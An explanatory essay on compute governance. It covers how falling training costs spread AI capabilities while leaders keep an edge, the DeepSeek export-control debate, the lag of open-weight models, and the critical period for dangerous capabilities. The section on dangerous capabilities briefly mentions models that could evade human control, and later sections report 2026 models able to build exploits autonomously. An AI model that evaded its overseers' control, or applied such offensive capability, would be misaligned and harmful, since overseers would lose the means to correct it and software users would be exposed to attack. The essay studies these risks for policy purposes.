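# Compute governance scholars on efficiency gains and the spread of AI capabilities

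## Why training gets cheaper, and the two effects that follow

An AI developer trains a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The total is the model's training compute, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and few organisations can pay for runs of that size. Researchers in compute governance, a branch of AI policy, therefore argue that a government that wants to oversee the most advanced AI can start with the organisations that buy the most computing.

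A model of a given quality costs less to train every year, so many developers will later be able to build what only the richest can build now. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that falling costs spread existing AI capabilities to more actors but also let the biggest spenders get more for their money, so those spenders can keep reaching new capabilities first.

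Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown posted the paper in November 2023 and revised it in February 2024. Pilz was then at Georgetown University and Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. A shorter version under the same title, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. It lists Brown as an independent researcher.

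Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) made an earlier version of this argument about data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, they asked what would happen if machine learning needed fewer examples. They found that firms could reach any given level of performance with less data, but would also get higher performance from any given dataset, so if all firms had the same algorithms, their ranking would not change. They concluded that it is only partly right to expect firms with little data to catch up with firms that have a lot. They ended by asking what would follow if the returns to other inputs, including computing, changed. Pilz and colleagues took up the case of computing and acknowledge that their model draws heavily on the earlier one.

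In the 2023 paper, *performance* is a quantity one can measure directly, such as a classifier's accuracy or a language model's test loss (how badly it predicts text it has not seen). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw language model compresses text, which is performance in this sense. A *capability* is a task the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves smoothly as compute grows, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. Some benchmarks measure performance, such as an image classification test, which measures what the classifier learned to do. Others, such as a set of exam questions, come closer to measuring a capability.

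### Two causes of falling cost

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Language models also became cheaper to train. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

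Training gets cheaper partly because chips improve. *Hardware price performance* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and for AI chips it doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Chips that handle numbers at lower precision improved it by up to another factor of ten.

The rest comes from *algorithmic efficiency*, the performance that a given number of training operations yields. In image recognition, the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. This estimate is loose, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Progress came unevenly, through separate inventions such as batch normalisation and residual connections.

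The two rates roughly account for the fall in the ImageNet price. Over four years, hardware improvements at that pace would cut the price by a factor of 4, and algorithmic improvements would cut it by a factor of about 40. Together they would cut it by a factor of about 160, while the observed fall was a factor of at least 200.

### How fast language models get cheaper

Those figures are dated and mostly concern image classifiers. For language models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about six each year.

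Getting to that number took some work, because most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two and no single one covers a long stretch of time. Ho and colleagues fitted a common scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a capability score C and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. They then related capability to training compute F:

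C = k ln F + A

Here k is the return to extra compute, and A captures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes built with the same recipe, and they had enough data for three families, each a generation of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, A rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed C therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

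The estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply a yearly fall of four- or fivefold, and Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, because a distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model.

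Other estimates vary widely. An earlier study of pre-training alone (the first large run, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) found gains of about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Anson Ho reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026 and guessed tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho warned that the guess might be different on another day, and also suspects that "algorithmic progress" is a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from better training data.

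The highest figures come from fitting a trend line to the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), and got 16- to 60-fold a year. This comes close to measuring what matters for diffusion, which is how much compute a latecomer needs to match an existing model. However, a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that a few models, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to match them appears to show a large efficiency gain.

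A low estimate comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who ran experiments instead of comparing published models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and removed its improvements one at a time. Most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older architecture, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, their results give an efficiency gain of about 2.1-fold a year since 2012, nearly all of it from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. This is a long extrapolation, since their models had at most 29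 million parameters. If it holds, efficiency at small scale has improved far less than the headline rates imply, perhaps twentyfold in total at 10^16 operations, which is less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would bring.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not just from more compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026).

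*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of *running* a model at a fixed level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, with algorithms responsible for about threefold. Cheaper use also widens access, but the 2023 argument concerns who can train a model.

### One curve, two shifts

Pilz and colleagues combine hardware and algorithms in a single function. Suppose an actor spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts the money into a budget of b operations:

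b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance p:

p = f_a(b)

Substituting the first line into the second gives performance as a function of money:

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

They call f_c *compute investment efficiency*, or compute efficiency for short. Both of its parts improve with time. Each year the same sum buys more operations, and the same number of operations trains a better model, so f_c(i) rises for every i. This conclusion also assumes that extra operations help, a premise that Tucker and colleagues state explicitly for data, and that there are enough training data and engineers who can keep a very large training run going.

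The curve f_c shows the performance (vertical axis) that each level of investment (horizontal axis) can achieve. A year later, the whole curve lies higher and further to the left. The leftward shift is the *access effect*. A given level of performance now takes less investment, so more actors can afford it. The upward shift is the *performance effect*. The same investment now buys higher performance, which benefits every actor, including the leader. Because both effects come from the same shift in the curve, an efficiency gain that helps followers catch up with today's frontier also helps the leader, unless performance has hit a ceiling.

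The graphs in the paper are conceptual. Pilz and colleagues make no claim about the slope of the curve, so readers cannot use the model alone to work out how large the leader's margin is or how long a follower must wait.

They imagine three kinds of actor to work out who gains which capabilities, and when. *Large compute investors* spend heavily to advance the frontier. *Secondary actors*, such as a company that builds AI tools into its products, spend significant sums without trying to lead. *Compute-limited actors* are individuals, academics and small collaborations. A hypothetical "Capability X" appears once performance passes a certain level. The large investor gets there first, the secondary actor next and the compute-limited actor last, and by then the first two have reached higher performance.

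The story rests on three simplifications:

- Each actor's spending stays constant over time.
- Everyone has equal access to improvements in efficiency.
- Actors can use only the models they train themselves.

None of these is true. Leading developers have raised their spending steeply and keep many of their methods secret. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, let people avoid the cost of training. The simplified case is still useful because it isolates the effect of cheaper training.

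### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose that training a model with Capability X costs $100 million today, and that three actors can spend $100 million, $5 million and $50,000. The first can train it now. The second must wait for the cost to fall by a factor of 20, and the third by a factor of 2,000. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the wait is ln(20)/ln(r) years for the second actor and ln(2,000)/ln(r) for the third.

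If hardware price performance doubles every two years, it improves about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with algorithmic progress, this makes training roughly four times cheaper each year if that progress is threefold a year, and roughly eight times cheaper if it is sixfold. The other rows in the table combine the same hardware trend with the bottom, middle and top of Anson Ho's range.

| Yearly fall in training cost | Wait for the $5 million actor | Wait for the $50,000 actor |
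|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 2.9 years | 7.4 years |
| 4-fold | 2.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 8-fold | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 14-fold | 1.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 71-fold | 0.7 years | 1.8 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the rate, so even the large disagreements between estimates change the second actor's date by only about two years. The third actor's date varies by more than five years.

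The leader can still buy 20 times as much compute as the second actor on the day the second actor reaches X, just as it could on the first day. By then, the leader's $100 million buys what would have cost $2 billion at the start. When the third actor reaches X, the same $100 million buys what would have cost $200 billion.

If the formula from Ho and colleagues holds, a constant 20-to-1 lead in compute produces a constant gap in capability score, not a 20-to-1 lead in capability. The gap is k ln 20, or about 0.5 points, which is close to the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on their scale. Estimating k separately from each Llama family gives gaps ranging from 0.36 to 0.6 points.

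The constant ratio also depends on how efficiency improves. The illustration assumes that progress multiplies everyone's budget by the same factor, which is one of several forms that Tucker and colleagues consider for data. Another of their forms adds a fixed amount. If progress had added the equivalent of $100 million of computing to each actor's budget, the leader's advantage over the second actor would have fallen from 20 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. Scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest instead that the factor grows with the size of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. The gap in *effective compute*, the compute that older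 methods would have needed for the same performance, would then widen even if neither developer changed its budget.

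## When the largest spenders keep their lead and when they lose it

Pilz and colleagues word their claim that leaders stay ahead in three ways. In the executive summary of their 2023 paper, large compute investors "maintain a performance advantage" as capabilities spread; in the body they "may sustain" it, and in the conference version they "can sustain" it. Pilz and colleagues also assume that higher performance still has some value. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Pilz call it "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve. So although cheaper training does not erode a lead by itself, other factors may.

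### What widens the lead

The basic model holds every budget constant, but leading developers have spent more on each generation of models. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years earlier. On these figures, the cost grew about 2.8-fold a year.

Suppose the leader in the earlier 20-to-1 example raises its spending 2.5-fold a year while the second actor stays at $5 million. If training gets four times cheaper each year, the second actor still reaches Capability X after 2.16 years, because that date depends only on its own budget and the price of training. By then, the leader outspends it by about 145 to 1. Pilz and colleagues also cite an estimate that large investors double their spending every two years, which would bring the ratio to only 42 to 1 by the same date. They expect spending to grow exponentially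 for only a limited time.

Leaders also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Rivals can then learn the methods only through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who change jobs. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own AI chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. In a footnote, Pilz and colleagues add that if models become good enough to speed up research on chips or algorithms, the developers with the most computing power could run the largest number of automated researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) described the gains from such AI-assisted research so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and predicted that they would grow within a few years.

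Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much private methods contribute to model performance. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, which far outweighed the other factors. The developer mattered far more among smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result. These results suggest that private methods have done more to reduce the compute small models need than to improve the best models.

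The estimates are noisy, because two models from the same firm could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. They also stop in March 2025. McCandlish's December 2026 remark about better algorithms suggests that the balance at the frontier has shifted since then, and algorithms that stay inside one company widen its lead.

Sometimes a small gain in performance unlocks a new capability, as happened with three-digit addition in large language models. Only the leader can offer that capability until costs fall further, and Pilz and colleagues think the leader may have a temporary monopoly. In zero-sum markets, even a tiny lead is profitable, because a trading firm gains from being slightly faster than its rivals and a lawyer from having the better argument. Lock-in protects a firm's market position after its technical lead has gone. For example, Google built its chatbot Bard into its search engine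 and office software, which may make it hard for users to switch to an equally good model.

### What narrows the lead

When performance reaches a ceiling, the leader can no longer improve, while cheaper training lets followers keep closing the gap. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so there is little left to gain. A voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands doesn't become more useful when its model learns rarer words. Technical ceilings, where a model has learned everything its training data can teach, seem to be rare. Hestness and colleagues found one only in a toy experiment, in 2017 work that Pilz and colleagues cite.

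Followers can also download released models, such as Meta's Llama 2 of July 2023. Competitors, states or terrorist groups may steal parameters that a developer has kept private. Paid access over the internet spreads capabilities, although the developer can set conditions on it. These routes give followers access to the leader's existing model but not the means to train the next one.

### What a small difference in loss is worth

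Diminishing returns are harder to judge, because they set in long before any ceiling. Take *reducible loss*, the part of a language model's test loss that better training can still remove. Suppose it is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, and the follower's reducible loss is 1. A leader with 20 times the compute has a loss of 20^(−0.05), or 0.861, so the gap is 0.139. If both then increase their compute 20-fold, the follower's loss falls to 0.861 and the leader's to 0.741. The absolute gap shrinks to 0.120, even though the leader still has 20 times the follower's compute and a loss 14% lower.

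At this exponent, the gap shrinks slowly. Effective compute has to grow about a millionfold to halve it, which takes ten years if the amount a dollar buys quadruples each year.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, built a theory on this shrinking gap. They compared a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a model, with a leader who starts from the same sum and multiplies it by 3.57 every year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. Loss L follows a published scaling law in compute C, where 1.7 is a floor that no model can beat:

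L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

A thousand dollars buys about 10^20 operations at the start. After t years, the meek developer's effective compute has grown by a factor of 3.92^t and the leader's by about 14^t, so the difference in loss is:

ΔL = 1070 × [(3.92^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)]

The gap in loss between the leader and the meek developer rises to about 0.2 after a little over three years and then declines. After ten years the leader spends over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, but its loss is only about 0.09 lower. The timing of the peak depends heavily on the scaling law's exponent. With an older scaling law, whose exponent is −0.057, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

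Their data give the theory mixed support. The gap between the best model overall and the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (word fragments) closed quickly, but when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They also doubt that the theory holds for models that learn by reinforcement or from synthetic data, since such models can go beyond imitating human text. It may also fail in adversarial settings, where a tiny edge can decide who wins.

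In the theory, both developers get the same algorithmic progress, but the transformer experiments described earlier cast doubt on that. Gundlach and colleagues infer from those experiments that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small models at two sizes for *Rethinking LLM Advancement* and also found that scale matters. Techniques that work at any scale, when combined, cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Techniques that need scale made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect at the larger size.

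In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which shares three authors with *Meek Models*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue that scale-dependent progress does not change the long-run result, because it acts like faster growth in the leader's budget. The choice of measure matters much more. They call a measure *meek* if the gap between the two developers eventually vanishes, even though one budget grows exponentially faster than the other, and *mighty* if the gap persists. Every measure with an upper limit is meek. Under some mild conditions on its shape, a measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, and few measures grow that slowly.

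The same skill can have one measure with a ceiling and another without. A chess program's win rate against humans cannot exceed 100%, and a cheap phone can now beat a world champion, but a program's strength relative to other programs may keep rising. Similarly, a model's success rate on four-hour software tasks cannot exceed 100%, but the length of the tasks it can complete has no limit. If a model fails each step of a task with probability ε, it completes tasks of about −ln(q)/ε steps with probability q, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can complete at the same success rate.

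The 20-to-1 example gives different answers in the same way. In this table the follower's loss and task length both start at 1.

| Measure of performance | Leader's margin at first | Margin once both have 20 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss, falling as compute^(−0.05) | 0.139 | 0.120 |
| Reducible loss, falling as compute^(−0.155) | 0.371 | 0.233 |
| Capability score of Ho and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 |
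| Task length, rising as compute^0.05 | 0.162 | 0.188 |

The leader's margin shrinks when measured by loss, stays the same when measured by capability score, and grows when measured by task length, although each developer's compute is the same in every row. Whether the leader's advantage lasts therefore depends on what people want from the model. A company that needs a chatbot for routine questions will soon stop paying extra for the leader's model, but one that wants weeks of engineering work done unattended will probably keep paying.

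The same uncertainty applies to whether leaders will keep outspending everyone else. In an essay written weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Epoch AI argued that better algorithms raise spending on compute because they increase what a larger training run can achieve. Spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while efficiency was improving quickly. That is only a correlation, and the essay also gives a precedent for the opposite outcome, in which spending on computers climbed to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then fell back as markets became saturated. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this pattern if it can replace human workers on a large scale. Fogelson and colleagues note that the gap in compute may shrink if revenue stops keeping pace with scale.

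### Distillation

Pilz and colleagues discuss downloads, paid access and theft, but they don't discuss distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. As Epoch AI describes it, distillation differs from most efficiency gains because it largely produces only an access effect. The follower benefits from money the leader has already spent.

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether efficiency could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lab with less compute can invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods or use their models.

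Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs have an advantage in inventing new techniques. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a rich lab can test more ideas, and OpenAI and Google developed many of the most notable innovations. Labs can sometimes copy an innovation quickly, as when several built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. But rich labs copy too, and a follower still has to spend months on a new training run while the leader keeps making progress.

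Distillation more clearly favours the follower. DeepSeek used R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, to train smaller models from the Qwen family. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several times on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Because the two figures differ so much, Epoch AI distrusts results from single benchmarks. There is less evidence on broad capabilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its recipe. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by several times without closing it.

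If distillation cuts the cost fivefold, the actor with $5 million in the example needs the price of Capability X to fall only fourfold. If the price falls fourfold each year, that takes one year instead of 2.2. Distillation does little to help others reach a capability that the leader has not yet shown to anyone, and leaders can reserve their best models for themselves or for chosen customers. Distilled models also tend to lose broad knowledge, and a lab that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

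### DeepSeek and the export-control dispute

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model at about the level of GPT-4, for $5.6 million. It released R1, which it built on V3, the following month, and on 27 January 2025 the NASDAQ fell by more than 3%. Many commentators concluded that large computing budgets no longer mattered much.

The $5.6 million covers the final training run, which took 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours at about $2 an hour. Heim (then at RAND, an American research organisation) and Huang pointed out in late January 2025 that this figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments, data and infrastructure. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which Sanderson and colleagues rate as no better than V3.

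Even at face value, the price was in line with the trend. GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier and reportedly cost $100 million, which implies that costs fell about fivefold a year. The two figures may not cover the same expenses, but this rate is well within the range of the estimates given earlier.

Heim and Huang explained DeepSeek's V3 with the two effects from the 2023 paper. DeepSeek had reached an existing capability with less compute, and the same gains would probably let companies with larger clusters build more powerful systems. They also suspected that DeepSeek's efficiency came partly from having plenty of compute for experiments, including Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained of having too few advanced chips and said the company needed four times the computing power to get comparable results.

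The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that these controls may speed up Chinese progress, because engineers who cannot buy more chips have to find ways to use fewer, while American engineers feel less pressure to do so. On this argument, once China can make its own leading chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient algorithms.

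Ashley Lin and Heim replied a week later in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They argued that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. Scarcity also limits the number of experiments a company can run. The controls had hardly taken effect, because Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules and the US government did not ban its export until October 2023.

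Both sides accept that V3 made a given capability cheaper. They disagree about whether DeepSeek would have found its methods with more chips, which nobody can observe. The record of who made the major inventions supports Lin and Heim, although V3 shows that a constrained lab can make a substantial advance. DeepSeek published its techniques, and Epoch AI expects the main ones to work at unprecedented scales, so richer rivals can use them too. For capabilities with an upper limit, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that chip controls can delay a rival but not hold it back permanently.

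### From better models to more copies

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (May 2025), Heim predicted that Chinese models would likely match American ones that year. Heim thought this mattered less than it seemed because the United States had roughly ten times China's total computing capacity. If AI systems work like remote employees, a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many of them in drug discovery, logistics or AI research.

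Heim's explanation resolves much of the apparent conflict between the 2023 claim and a country matching the leaders at the frontier with a tenth of their compute. The 2023 curve relates performance to the money spent on training one model, and American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A rival with much less total compute can therefore match one of those runs by concentrating its resources. Heim expected this to get harder as training runs grow, because matching a cluster of 100,000 leading Nvidia chips might require 300,000 of Huawei's best.

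In 2023 Pilz and colleagues mentioned running more copies of a model as something leaders could still do for defence when performance approached a ceiling. By 2025 Heim treated it as the main American advantage, with or without a ceiling. Heim's argument extends the earlier remark without changing the formal model. But it weakens any forecast that the country with the most compute will always have the best model, because a large total of compute helps at the frontier only if companies put enough of it into training.

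The predicted parity had not arrived by April 2026. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were still behind on its capabilities index, by a margin that had changed little, and quoted Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying the gap may be widening.

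## Dangerous capabilities and the time before they spread

A lead of a few months matters most when the leader's new capability is dangerous. Pilz and colleagues are thinking of models that could automate cyberattacks, help design biological weapons, produce targeted disinformation or evade human control. Most of these capabilities probably require high performance, so large compute investors will usually reach them first. The access effect then brings them within reach of smaller developers, even if the leader keeps its model private. Heim and Pilz add that by the time a small company reaches one dangerous capability, the leader may already have a more dangerous one.

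Pilz and colleagues note an exception to this argument in a footnote. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Specialised biological tools like this could help someone develop a weapon, and training them takes only a modest budget. There is no reason to expect the richest developers to build such tools first, so watching those developers gives no early warning.

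### The critical period

Pilz and colleagues define the *critical period* as the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. Heim and Pilz expect it to be short. Most of the advice in the 2023 paper is about using this period well or making it longer, so the value of the advice depends on how long the period lasts. A software company may fix a flaw in weeks, but a government may need years to pass a law and build an agency to enforce it.

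The paper is inconsistent about when the period begins. The main text counts from the discovery of the capability, while the conclusion counts from when developers disclose it. Between discovery and disclosure, only the developer can prepare. A developer that tests poorly may also discover the capability only after malicious users have access to the model.

In the earlier example, the price of training falls eightfold a year, and an actor with a twentieth of the leader's budget catches up after 1.4 years. If the leader takes six months to find the capability and report it, the government has 11 months left before that actor catches up. Cutting the actor's access to compute by a factor of ten would add about 13 months, or only six or seven months with the fastest price fall in the earlier table, 71-fold a year. If someone steals or publishes the leader's weights, the government's remaining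 time ends that day, whatever training costs.

### What the recommendations do with the time

Testing comes first, because people can use the critical period only if they know it has begun. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test whether their models can cause harm and to assess risks more broadly. They doubt that commercial incentives will always favour work on the most severe risks, so they ask governments to scrutinise developers' decisions and methods. Governments could also require developers to share information about their advanced models, either publicly or with selected agencies. If an agency learns about a capability early, it can still choose between slowing its spread and preparing for it.

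Controls on access to compute and to models could lengthen the time before dangerous capabilities spread. A few cloud companies probably own a large share of all AI compute and rent it out. They could check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm. As a precedent, Pilz and colleagues cite Amazon's cloud business, which dropped the social media site Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They also recommend *structured access*, in which a developer lets responsible researchers study a model without publishing its weights, which can't be recalled once they are out. Heim and Pilz add information security, since theft also spreads a model.

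Other measures are meant to limit harm once the capability has spread. If DNA synthesis companies screen their orders and governments control certain laboratory equipment, a person who has learned from a model how to make a pathogen may still be unable to make it.

The most ambitious idea is to use stronger models to defend against weaker ones. A leading developer's model could find software vulnerabilities before people can exploit them with weaker models, or detect disinformation automatically. The performance effect helps the defender here. Developers may see little profit in building such defences, so Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments pay for them.

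### When defence fails

Having a better model doesn't always provide a better defence. Someone might use a mediocre protein predictor to design a toxic agent for which it is hard to find a cure, even with a very capable predictor. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that the balance between attack and defence varies widely across military technologies and that missiles, for example, probably favour the attacker.

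The defender also needs a large enough lead. It will have one over individuals, but an authoritarian state or a reckless company can train models much closer to the frontier. The lead shrinks further as performance nears a ceiling, although a rich defender can still run many more copies of its model.

A defence that works technically may still be illegal or unacceptable. Automated protection of a computer network may need access to sensitive systems and permission to act without human approval, which creates its own risks. Protecting people from manipulation by AI might require monitoring their private messages. Models that nobody can control pose an even harder problem because they are poorly suited to defence. Even if every leading developer refuses to deploy such a model, cheaper training makes it more likely that somebody else eventually will.

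For these cases, Pilz and colleagues propose restricting development itself as a fallback. They want governments to prepare measures in advance, such as moratoria on particular areas of research. They also discuss a proposal for leading developers to pause together when they find a capability too dangerous to pursue. Such a pause works only while few actors can train such models, and the access effect keeps increasing that number. If the price fell eightfold each year, even the $50,000 actor in the example would reach the level at which the leader paused in under four years, unless the pause also slowed the progress that makes training cheaper. A long pause would therefore need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and Pilz and colleagues concede that even this might not be enough.

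### How far open-weight models trail

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, malicious actors who can pay for the hardware can run it too. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models is therefore the closest thing to a measurement of the critical period.

Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures only cyber capabilities.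 Barry does too in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index that Epoch AI built for the purpose.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
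| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out on 4 November | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December | 93 days |
| AISI | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

Raschka gives two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better one appears. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to what a model can do in practice, since developers cannot tune their models to questions they have never seen. If so, the public scores make followers look closer than they are. All these measurements start from the day a closed model became available, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If they did, the time since discovery is longer than the table suggests, though only the developer could have used the capability during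 that extra time.

It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up with the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate of their general lag grew slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found the lag in cyber capabilities had shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7.

A follower can also lag less on one dangerous skill than it does overall. Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's CAISI, found it similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar on cyber tasks to one from February 2026. A government that relied on the general lag would have expected about two more months to prepare than it had. But Epoch AI's two indices show a longer lag on cyber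 than in general, so the pattern may depend on the choice of tests.

### Hacking ability in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic did much of what the 2023 paper recommends. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release, and launched Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive use. Anthropic's researchers call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. Selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

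The head start lasted less than five months. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said the model's hacking ability was strong enough to delay releasing the weights for two weeks. Selected security partners tested the model before Z.ai made it available for anyone to download. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. Barry's estimate is consistent with this timing. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the 6–7 months back from October and arrive at March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared.

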